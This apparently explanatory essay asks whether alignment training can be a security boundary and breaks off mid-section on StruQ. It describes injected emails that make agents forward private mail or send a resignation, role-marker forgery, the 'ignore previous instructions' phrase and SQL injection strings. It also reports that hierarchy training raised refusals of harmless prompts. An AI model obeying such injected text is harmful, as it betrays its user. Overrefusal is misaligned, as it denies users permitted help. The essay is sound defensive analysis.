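# Can alignment training serve as a security boundary against malicious inputs?

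## Aligned models and the two ways of attacking them

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing what is likely to follow everything written so far. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these models to build chat assistants and agents, which use tools to send email, run code or browse the web. Before release, the developers give each model further training, called alignment training, to shape what it refuses and whose instructions it follows. A user may try to defeat this training to get help that the model was trained to withhold, and an outsider may try to defeat it to turn someone else's agent against its owner. In ordinary software, a security boundary is a point where a program enforces a stated rule for every input an attacker can supply. Whether alignment training can serve as one depends on how a model produces its output and what the training changes.

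### One sequence of tokens

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A sampler draws one token and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. The higher a setting called temperature, the more often the sampler picks unlikely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Agents act through the same loop. To send an email, an agent produces tokens that name the email tool and fill in the address and text, and ordinary software then carries out the call.

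Anything meant to influence the answer has to be in that one sequence. The harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, shows how the sequence is built. Each message has one of five roles. The system message holds settings such as the date, and the developer message holds the application's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. User messages hold the user's input, assistant messages hold the model's earlier output, and tool messages hold whatever a tool returned, such as a web page or the contents of an inbox. A program joins the messages into a flat list of numbers. Special tokens mark where each message starts (number 200006) and ends (number 200007), and the name of the role appears between them. OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system at the top and tool at the bottom, but the model itself has to apply the ranking,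 because the role labels are only tokens in the context and their effect depends on training.

In the same guide, OpenAI warns that describing an output format in the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee the result. For a guarantee, the developer must write a grammar and enforce it during sampling, so that the sampler never picks a token that would break the format. This works because a program can check a format token by token, but nobody has a grammar for a rule such as "do not follow instructions from strangers".

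Ordinary software can at least protect the role markers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The top teams often typed role markers into their emails so that the rest would look like a new request from the user, and the organisers stripped such markers out for the second phase. This stops the forgery, but the remaining words of the email stay in the sequence and affect the next token as any other words do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that inside a model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

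In the best-known demonstration, from September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside used a simple app whose prompt told a model to translate the user's text from English to French. He typed a sentence telling the model to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and it did. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the app had joined its prompt and Goodside's sentence and fed them to the model as a single command.

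### What alignment training changes

Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. A model that has only been pretrained continues a request for malware with whatever would plausibly follow such a request in its training data, which can include working code.

Alignment training follows pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then further training to make the model an assistant that fits a published statement of values. Paid workers help by choosing between responses and by trying to make the model misbehave.

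The first stage is usually supervised. People or other models write example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer wants, such as by fully answering a question about recipes or refusing a request for ransomware. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training lowers −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which raises the probability of each token of y. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the developer has now chosen the text.

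In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, which are then scored. For preference training, people or models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer either fits a separate scoring model to those choices or trains on the choices directly. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A common version maximises the expected value of r(x, y) − β·KL(p ‖ p₀), where r is the score for answer y to prompt x, p is the model being trained, p₀ is the model after the supervised stage, KL measures how far p's distribution has moved from p₀'s, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers can include attacks among the prompts, as OpenAI does with injected instructions found by an automated attacker.

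Alignment training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without adding an explicit rule such as "if the request is for malware, refuse". The model refuses a harmful request because training has made refusal the likely continuation of similar sequences. How likely it is depends on the entire sequence, including the part that the attacker writes. The probability of a harmful answer also never reaches zero, because the model's last step turns a score zᵢ for each token into a probability exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is always positive. That probability can be so small, say one in a trillion, that nobody would ever see the result, and many samplers cut off the least likely tokens altogether. But they cut off whichever tokens are unlikely in that context, whether harmful or harmless.

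In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. When the model answered each request once, their evaluators counted none of the answers as a successful attack. They then sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common tool for running models at home, and an AI evaluator found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers describe the safety behaviour as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The figure of half is imprecise because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and the evaluator had a hundred chances to make a mistake on each request. The model is also old, and newer ones refuse far more reliably, though they still sample their refusals from a distribution.

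### The malware case and the inbox case

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, defines a jailbreak as a transformation T of a prompt P that the model would refuse. The attacker sends T(P) instead of P, and the attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. The response has to be judged against P because T(P) may look nothing like it.

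In prompt injection, strictly defined, a third party plants an instruction in content that the model reads, so that the model acts against its user. IBM uses the term more loosely, to cover both "direct" injection, where users type the hostile text themselves, as Goodside did, and "indirect" injection, where someone hides it in a web page, an email or an image. Only indirect injection fits the strict definition, and it is the kind that endangers agents.

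Two cases illustrate the difference. In the malware case, a user tries to persuade a model to write malicious code, perhaps by asking it to play a character without rules or by presenting the work as a security exercise. In the inbox case, a user asks an agent to summarise new email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward private mail to an outside address. If the agent complies, it sends the mail as though the user had asked for it.

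| | Malware case | Inbox case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| Attacker | The user | Anyone who can get an email into the inbox |
| Who suffers | People whose machines the code later infects | The user, and those who wrote the private mail |
| What the attacker sees | Every reply | As a rule nothing, unless the stolen mail arrives |
| Number of attempts | As many as the account, the fees and the attacker's patience allow | Few per inbox without leaving traces, but any number of inboxes |

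The attacker who wants malware has the easier position. The attacker learns from each refusal which wording failed, and can run the code to see whether it works. If the model's weights are public, no provider can notice the attempts or close the account. Developers also have difficulty because permitted and forbidden requests resemble each other. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent, without the released product's extra safeguards, on 61 malicious requests, such as those for malware and covert monitoring software. It ran each request ten times, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. The model also helped with 98.4% of 61 permitted requests, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 helped slightly more often on the permitted set (99.7%) but refused less often on the malicious one (83.6%).

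Anthropic notes that its toughest injection tests give attackers knowledge of the target system and repeated attempts without risk of detection, both of which attackers usually lack in practice. It is reasonable to assume they lack these advantages when attacking one company's private system, but less so with a mass-market assistant, since an attacker can open an account and practise on a private copy of the victim's setup before sending a hostile email.

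The LLMail-Inject contest fell somewhere between these conditions. Participants knew how the assistant fetched emails and which defences it had, and after each submission they learned which steps had worked. They could not see the model's output, its system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. The organisers collected 208,095 distinct attack prompts from 839 people. About 29,000 of these made the assistant call the email tool, and about 3,000 of those also got past the detectors. Some successful attacks needed no technical trick. In one email, a friendly "Nate" complained that the boss was yelling, asked for the confirmation to be sent with "that cool tool", and promised pizza and beer.

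The problem also exists outside contests. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an email injection that Microsoft listed in the public register of software flaws in 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing messages written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

### Attack success rate

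Researchers summarise such tests with the attack success rate. Suppose a tester sends ten different malware requests once each, and the model complies with one. The success rate for one attempt is 10%. Now the tester sends each request up to five times and counts it as a success if the model complies at least once. If every try has the same chance p of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 10% and k = 5, this is about 41%, so the model would comply with about four of the ten requests, although it is no weaker. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a 1% success rate per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries.

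The average success rate is misleading because real requests differ in difficulty. A rate of 1% can mean that every request succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. After ninety tries, about 60% of requests will have succeeded at least once in the first case, but only 1% in the second. Published figures lie in between. On a benchmark of injection attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Fable 5 of 0.6% after one attempt and 6.5% after fifteen, where the formula would predict 8.6%.

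An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Claude Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts worked, each on a different task, so the attacker succeeded in 0.07% of attempts and on 14% of tasks.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how often researchers mix such numbers up. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 answers per request, any of which could count as a success, while the older one had a single answer. Even a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

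Testing an attack also requires deciding what counts as success. This is easy in the inbox case, because a program can check whether the agent called the email tool with the attacker's address. The malware case requires judging the content of the answer, and simple checks can get this badly wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when an AI evaluator read the answers for useful content. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

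### Two answers

One view is that alignment training cannot guarantee security, because it only shifts probabilities and no developer can train on every sequence that an attacker might write part of. David C holds this view and calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

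The other answer is that training can make attacks harder, even if it can't rule them out. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI concedes that firm guarantees are hard to give and that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It still trains against new attacks because each round can make the next successful attack rarer and harder to find. In one example from the post, OpenAI's own automated attacker planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

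Both answers can be true at once, but they lead to different conclusions about what an agent with this kind of protection should have access to. An attack with a 0.1% success rate will probably fail against a single inbox, but across 10,000 inboxes it will cause ten leaks on average.

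## What makes something a security boundary

Security engineers ask whether a protection holds for every input, which an average success rate cannot show. This standard dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs. Anyone who could log in might then write a program to reach files above their clearance. A panel of specialists studied how to prevent this, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a defence would need.

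### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another program. The monitor consults a table that lists what each user or program may do with each thing on the system, and it blocks whatever the table does not permit. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
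- It must be tamper-proof, so that the users and programs it controls cannot change it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it stopped checking while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system could be counted as the monitor instead, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to analyse completely. It also could not protect itself, since testers had already broken into it several times.

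Anderson doubted that a system could be proved secure by having a "tiger team" attack it. These teams had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. Even if a team failed, the owner would learn only that the system's security was unknown, because the result depended on the team's skill and other flaws might remain. AI developers test their models in much the same way, which they call red-teaming, and Anderson would not have accepted a model's surviving it as evidence of security.

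Saltzer and Schroeder explained why this kind of evidence is so hard to get in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and anyone trying to prove that it does must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the two offered eight design principles, which they regarded as warnings rather than absolute rules.

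| Principle | What it asks of the designer |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple enough to inspect line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object |
| Open design | Do not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the protection works |
| Separation of privilege | Where possible, require two keys that different people hold |
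| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the access that the job needs |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery as possible between users |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly |

They add that complete mediation requires a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". In the inbox case, the agent would have to determine with certainty whether a request to forward mail came from the user or the hostile email.

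Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Many commercial systems of the time had enough of these features that any breach was probably deliberate, but in their view such systems still provided no security. By the same reasoning, an agent that never forwards private mail by accident may still forward it when an attacker tries to make it do so.

### Boundaries and mitigations in Windows

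Software vendors need a practical version of these ideas to decide which reported weaknesses to fix. Microsoft publishes its rules in *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first issued in 2018 and last revised in May 2026. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a division that keeps more trusted parts of a system, including their programs and their data, apart from less trusted ones, and lists ten such boundaries. Each has a goal precise enough for an outsider to show that Windows has failed to meet it. For example, the kernel boundary must prevent a program without administrator rights from reaching or changing the code and data of the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a researcher finds a way to do so and the flaw is serious enough, Microsoft intends to issue a fix.

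Microsoft keeps a separate list of defence-in-depth features, or mitigations, which make attacks harder but have limits built into their design. One is address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses so that an attacker does not know where to find them. An attacker who guesses or learns an address can bypass it. Microsoft does not promise to fix such bypasses, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary, or a trick such as deceiving the user, to do damage. It still improves many of these features and pays rewards for reports about some of them.

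A vendor can also change its mind about what it can defend. User Account Control is the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Microsoft gave up on it as a boundary before releasing it, after members of an internal security team showed that it was indefensible. Microsoft shipped it anyway, and it still helped get applications to stop running with administrator rights.

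A security boundary requires a rule that a program enforces for every input, and any breach must count as a flaw that the vendor should fix. A mitigation makes attacks rarer or harder but is not guaranteed to stop them all. Boundaries do fail, and Microsoft releases fixes for Windows every month. When an attack breaches the kernel boundary, some piece of code does not do what the rule requires, and correcting that code restores the rule.

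Microsoft judges attacks on AI products by what they do to users' data and accounts. Its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. The harmful content that a jailbreak produces falls under a separate heading with no severity ratings.

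*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. It counts carefully worded system prompts and Microsoft's own injection classifier as probabilistic. Running a model at temperature zero to remove its randomness would not make it a deterministic defence in this sense, because an attacker can still look for an input that leads to a forbidden action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes this point in arguing against relying on the model alone.

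### A trained model as the monitor

If a developer relies on alignment training alone to protect the inbox, the model has to do the reference monitor's job and check whether the user asked for each email before sending it.

In one sense the training is always invoked, because every token comes from the trained parameters. But the parameters contain no separate step that checks each request against a table of permissions, and whether the user's wishes affect a particular tool call depends on the context. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Anderson's requirements to audit defences for agents. On the requirement that a defence always be invoked, it gives partial credit to training a model to rank its sources of instructions and to training it to ignore instructions inside marked data. It gives no credit to rules in the system prompt.

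Li and colleagues judge that trained defences and written rules both fail on tampering. An email cannot alter a model's parameters, but the rule and the untrusted text reach the model in the same input, where the text can override the rule. Every monitor reads input from the people it controls, so reading untrusted input cannot by itself count as a failure. A login program reads whatever password an attacker types, but no password changes how the program compares it with the right one, because the programmer fixed that in advance. An email that says "the account owner has already approved forwarding to this address", however, can change what the model takes the rule to require.

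Verification is the hardest requirement for a trained model to meet. GCOS III failed it with at most 300,000 instructions, and a language model has billions of parameters whose individual roles people mostly cannot explain. Even a smaller model would need a specification to be checked against, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that no formal specification defines which actions a model acting as a monitor should allow after which events. Ordinary software can meet the requirement. Li and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers have formally proved correct.

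Li and colleagues support these verdicts by argument alone, since their experiments test the software around the model. Most of the software that people depend on would also fail Anderson's standard. The Windows kernel is far larger than GCOS III and nobody has verified all of it, yet Microsoft defends a boundary around it. Microsoft's practice suggests a more lenient test, under which a boundary needs a rule clear enough to show when someone has broken it and a repair that restores it.

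The malware case fails the lenient test because nobody can say exactly where legitimate security work ends and malware begins. The inbox case has a fairly clear rule, which is that the agent should send mail only where the user has asked it to. But after a successful attack, the developer has no fix that guarantees the agent will follow that rule. The developer can train the model on the malicious email and others like it, which makes such emails less likely to work but doesn't rule any of them out.

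Researchers who apply Anderson's requirements to agents therefore tend to put the monitor in ordinary software, at the point where the agent calls a tool. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes every credible action-level defence as such a monitor. This software can also fail, for example by guarding one route to a file but leaving another open.

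### SQL injection and parameterised queries

Programs had trouble separating commands from data long before language models. The best-known example is SQL injection, which takes its name from the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a webmail site lets Alice search her messages by sender, and a careless developer builds the query by pasting strings together:

```
"SELECT subject, body FROM messages
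 WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = '" + input + "'"
```

If Alice types `bob`, the last line becomes `WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = 'bob'`, and she sees Bob's messages to her. If she types the textbook attack, `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT subject, body FROM messages
WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark Alice typed ends the string early, so the database reads the rest of her input as part of the command. Because SQL evaluates AND before OR, a message now matches if Alice owns it and the sender is blank, or if '1' equals '1'. The second condition is always true, so the search returns everybody's mail.

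A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, has placeholders where the data will go:

```
SELECT subject, body FROM messages
WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?
```

The program sends this text first, and supplies the values only after the database has parsed it and determined what the command does. The database therefore treats the attack string as a value, searches for a sender whose name is the eleven characters `' OR '1'='1`, and finds none. It doesn't need to recognise the string as an attack. The protection works for every possible string, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, because no value can reach the part of the database that interprets commands.

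The guarantee is also narrow. If the developer forgets to restrict a parameterised query to the owner's messages, it will return everybody's mail without any attack. Placeholders can stand for values but not for table or column names, so a developer who lets users choose which column to sort by has to check the choice against a fixed list.

### Checking, escaping and blocking

Besides parameterisation, developers also deal with hostile input through input validation, which checks that the input fits a defined format before the program uses it. If the webmail site asks for a message number, the program can accept a string of one to ten digits and reject everything else, including the attack string.

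Researchers in language-theoretic security, such as Len Sassaman and Sergey Bratus, have worked out when this kind of check can succeed. They treat the valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. The program first runs a recogniser, which accepts strings in the set and rejects all others, and then acts only on the accepted strings. For simple formats such as dates or correctly nested brackets, a recogniser can always finish with the right answer. But if the input can be an arbitrary program, and "valid" means that the program will never do harm when run, no recogniser can be right in every case. Validation therefore gives a guarantee only for a format that is precise and decidable, and it makes the system safe only if everything in that format is harmless.

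Many useful formats allow harmful strings. A search box for names has to accept O'Brien, which contains the apostrophe that the SQL attack relies on. An email can contain any text, including a request for private mail. Banning instructions from emails would not help, because ordinary emails are full of them ("please send me the figures by Friday"). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting input that fails explicit criteria, but warns that input that passes can still carry hostile instructions.

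Escaping means rewriting characters that have a special meaning so that the receiving program treats them as ordinary text. In SQL, the program doubles each quotation mark, and the search becomes `sender = ''' OR ''1''=''1'`, which the database reads as a single harmless string. This works only if the program escapes every value and follows the database's rules exactly. Escaping doesn't protect a value outside quotation marks. If the query ends in `WHERE id =` followed by the user's input, then `1 OR 1=1` changes the query's meaning even though it contains no characters to escape.

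English has no escape character that turns a sentence into inert text. The nearest equivalent is to mark the untrusted part of the prompt. In Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, the program encodes the untrusted text or puts a special character between its words, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. The program applies the marks reliably, but the model may still obey instructions in the marked text, and Microsoft classifies the technique as probabilistic.

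A blocklist is a list of known attacks, or patterns typical of them, that a program rejects. Web application firewalls, which inspect traffic before it reaches a website, often use one. A firewall that blocks `' OR '1'='1` may let through `' OR 2>1 --`, which has the same effect because the two hyphens make the database ignore whatever follows. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes such firewalls as at best a safety net for known attacks, and compares them to the models that companies use to screen prompts. David C warns against filtering for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them in infinitely many ways.

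Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains why blocklists are a poor basis for security. A mistake in a blocklist lets an attacker in, perhaps unnoticed, whereas a mistake in a list of permitted inputs blocks a legitimate user, who complains.

Alignment training is more like a blocklist than a parameterised query, because the model has to judge from the content whether something is an attack. It does this much better than a list of phrases, and can recognise attacks in wordings or languages that its developers never tried. But its protection still depends on recognising the attack, which the database in the webmail example does not have to do.

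### The confusable deputy

David C argues in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among those that lost data to it in the 2010s. David C writes that better tools and defaults have since made it rare on websites. Where it persists, a developer has usually left out a fix that has existed for decades.

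Developers have no such fix for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce the difference. David C lists the main lines of research on prompt injection as detecting attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking the data. In his view, all of them try to add a distinction that the model itself lacks. A company that expects someone to develop an equivalent of the parameterised query may build a system that cannot be safe without it. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused.

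The comparison also fails because people want a model to use the meaning of its input. A database can store and compare a string without interpreting it, but a model that summarises an email has to let the email influence what it writes. Computer scientists call the strictest form of separation noninterference, which means that nothing one party does can affect what another party observes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) draws its definition of security from this idea. Noninterference across the whole output would make summaries impossible. A designer would rather let the email affect the summary but not which tools the agent calls. Even that is too strict for some jobs, since an agent that reads a software manual often has to follow the steps in it.

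David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. The name comes from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could choose a file to receive its debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler was acting as the user's deputy, and it used its own authority to do something the user had no authority to do.

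The agent in the inbox case is in the same position, because it has the user's permission to send mail but a stranger supplies the request. Hardy's compiler was fixable, because a system can require each request to carry proof of the requester's own authority. Saltzer and Schroeder describe one such proof, the capability, as an unforgeable ticket for access to a particular object. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks no such change would fix it. He advises assuming that an attacker who can get text into the model can use every tool it has, and choosing the tools accordingly.

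The malware case does not fit this description, because the user asks for malware in their own name and the model correctly attributes the request to them.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on alignment training as a security boundary rests on four premises:

1. A security boundary must hold for every input that an attacker can supply.
2. Training fixes a model's behaviour only on the inputs that the developer sampled.
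3. Nothing in the model's input certifies who wrote which part.
4. Attackers choose their inputs after training, and adapt them to the model.

Therefore, alignment training is not a security boundary. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calls safety training "a useful heuristic, never a security boundary". It adds that a model may refuse to write an injection for a user but still act on the same text when it comes from an attacker.

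The first premise follows from the definition, but it cannot mean that the chance of failure must be zero. An attacker might guess a cryptographic key on the first try, but engineers still rely on encryption because they can calculate that guessing is hopeless with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to defeat a protection its work factor. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough if the attacker has to type each guess, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in about half a second. Alignment training could qualify in a similar way if someone could show that every successful attack takes more resources than attackers have. A measured success rate does not show this, because it covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Some developers would reply that, in practice, security requires only that attacks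 take enough effort.

Models do more than memorise their training examples. Training on some inputs changes a model's response to countless others, so it can refuse a request unlike any it was trained on. The second premise is only that training does not establish what the model will do with those other inputs. Developers test ordinary software on samples too, but with a parameterised query they can also reason from the code that no value will ever reach the parser. They would need a comparable proof for a language model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* instead offers a theorem that alignment training can improve average behaviour but cannot guarantee worst-case behaviour in models that represent instructions and data in the same way.

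The third premise matters only for prompt injection. In the malware case, everyone knows who wrote the request, but that does not help. For the inbox case, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes what certification would require. A trusted part of the system must classify each input as command or data by the channel it came through, not by its content. It must be able to check the classification before anything runs, and an attacker must not be able to alter the check. No input classified as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. A processor meets this standard when it looks up whether a region of memory may hold instructions, instead of guessing from the bytes stored there.

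Role markers can partly serve as a security boundary if the surrounding software strips out forged ones. But every message in the inbox gets the same marker, whether it comes from the user's manager or an attacker. The protection also depends on how reliably a model can learn to treat text according to its marker.

The fourth premise explains why rare failures matter. If a model handled all but one in a million inputs correctly, and its inputs arrived at random, most users would never see a failure. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can keep changing a promising one until it works. Developers also adapt, by watching for attacks and retraining the model. Between updates, though, the model stays the same, so anyone who has found an input that works can reuse it or sell it.

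## Whether a model can learn whose instructions to follow

Developers usually know where each part of a model's input came from, because their own software assembles the input. In the inbox case, the system prompt comes from the developer, the request from the user and the emails from a mail server. Developers can label these parts and train the model to weigh instructions by their source. If that training always worked, the agent would never follow instructions in an email, so it would matter much less that nothing in an email proves who wrote it.

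### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI calls its version of this training the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection to the lack of privilege levels in language models. It compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full rights. It proposes ranking system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output and tool results.

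A model should sometimes follow a lower-ranked instruction. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. If the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar, the bot should ignore the request. Wallace and colleagues also wanted the bot to ignore requests unrelated to its job, such as explaining a physics equation.

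To generate training examples of instructions that fit together, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into pieces and put the pieces at different levels of the ranking. They trained the model to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. They also generated examples of conflicting instructions, and trained the model to answer those as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

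The researchers' example closely resembles the inbox case. An email from "bob" proposes a meeting at ten, then orders the assistant to forward every message in the inbox. Let x be the conversation without that order, x′ the conversation with it, and y a good answer to x, such as "Bob wants to meet at ten". Training lowers −log p(y | x′), which makes the model more likely to give the ordinary answer even when the hostile order is present. To get realistic attacks, the researchers trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it whenever an attack worked on the first. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as something the model should ignore.

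Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, so the model had learned something broader than its examples. Training also worked much better than describing the ranking in the system prompt. But the model refused more often on two sets of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

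### Training against a live attacker

OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between system and user, and changed the training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking through sets of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

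A system message that forbids revealing a PIN rules out every response containing the PIN. If a user then demands the PIN, none of the remaining responses can satisfy the demand, so the model should ignore it.

This formula resolves contradictions, but a hostile email doesn't have to contradict anything. An agent can summarise the inbox and also forward it, so an agent that followed the formula literally would do both. To rule out the forwarding, either a higher-ranked message has to forbid actions that the user did not request, or the training has to give tool results no authority at all, as Wallace and colleagues did.

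Each training task in IH-Challenge consists of a high-ranked instruction, a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys it, and a blank for the lower-ranked message. An attacker model fills the blank, tests its message on the current version of the defender, the model being trained, and revises it based on the result until a fixed budget runs out. The defender then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely. The attacker has to find new weaknesses as the defender improves.

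Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect wrong priorities rather than the difficulty of the task. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, a helpfulness score on sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Mini. The share of attacks the model resisted in OpenAI's internal collection of injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and people who could adapt their attacks still succeeded. The company hired 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task, shared among those who succeeded. Attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per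 assignment on the retrained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). Adding a second model to check the responses reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

These rates describe one person working on one task. Most combinations went to 17 people. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88%. The true figure is probably lower, because some tasks are hard for everyone. But an attacker needs only one person to find a working message and pass it on.

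Guo and colleagues also reversed the reward and trained an attacker against the retrained model, which they held fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training. The retrained model was also slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Other researchers have varied the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before it answers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe than those near the bottom.

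### StruQ and SecAlign

Sizhe Chen and colleagues developed a simpler scheme with two levels, instructions and data. The first version, StruQ (short for "structured queries"), borrows the idea behind the parameterised query. Ordinary software puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted text in separate slots, divided by reserved tokens, and removes any imitation of those tokens from the untrusted text. The developers then train the model on examples, some with an instruction in the data, where the correct answer responds only to the prompt. As in Wallace and colleagues' method, the training raises the probability of a good answer y given the contaminated input x′.

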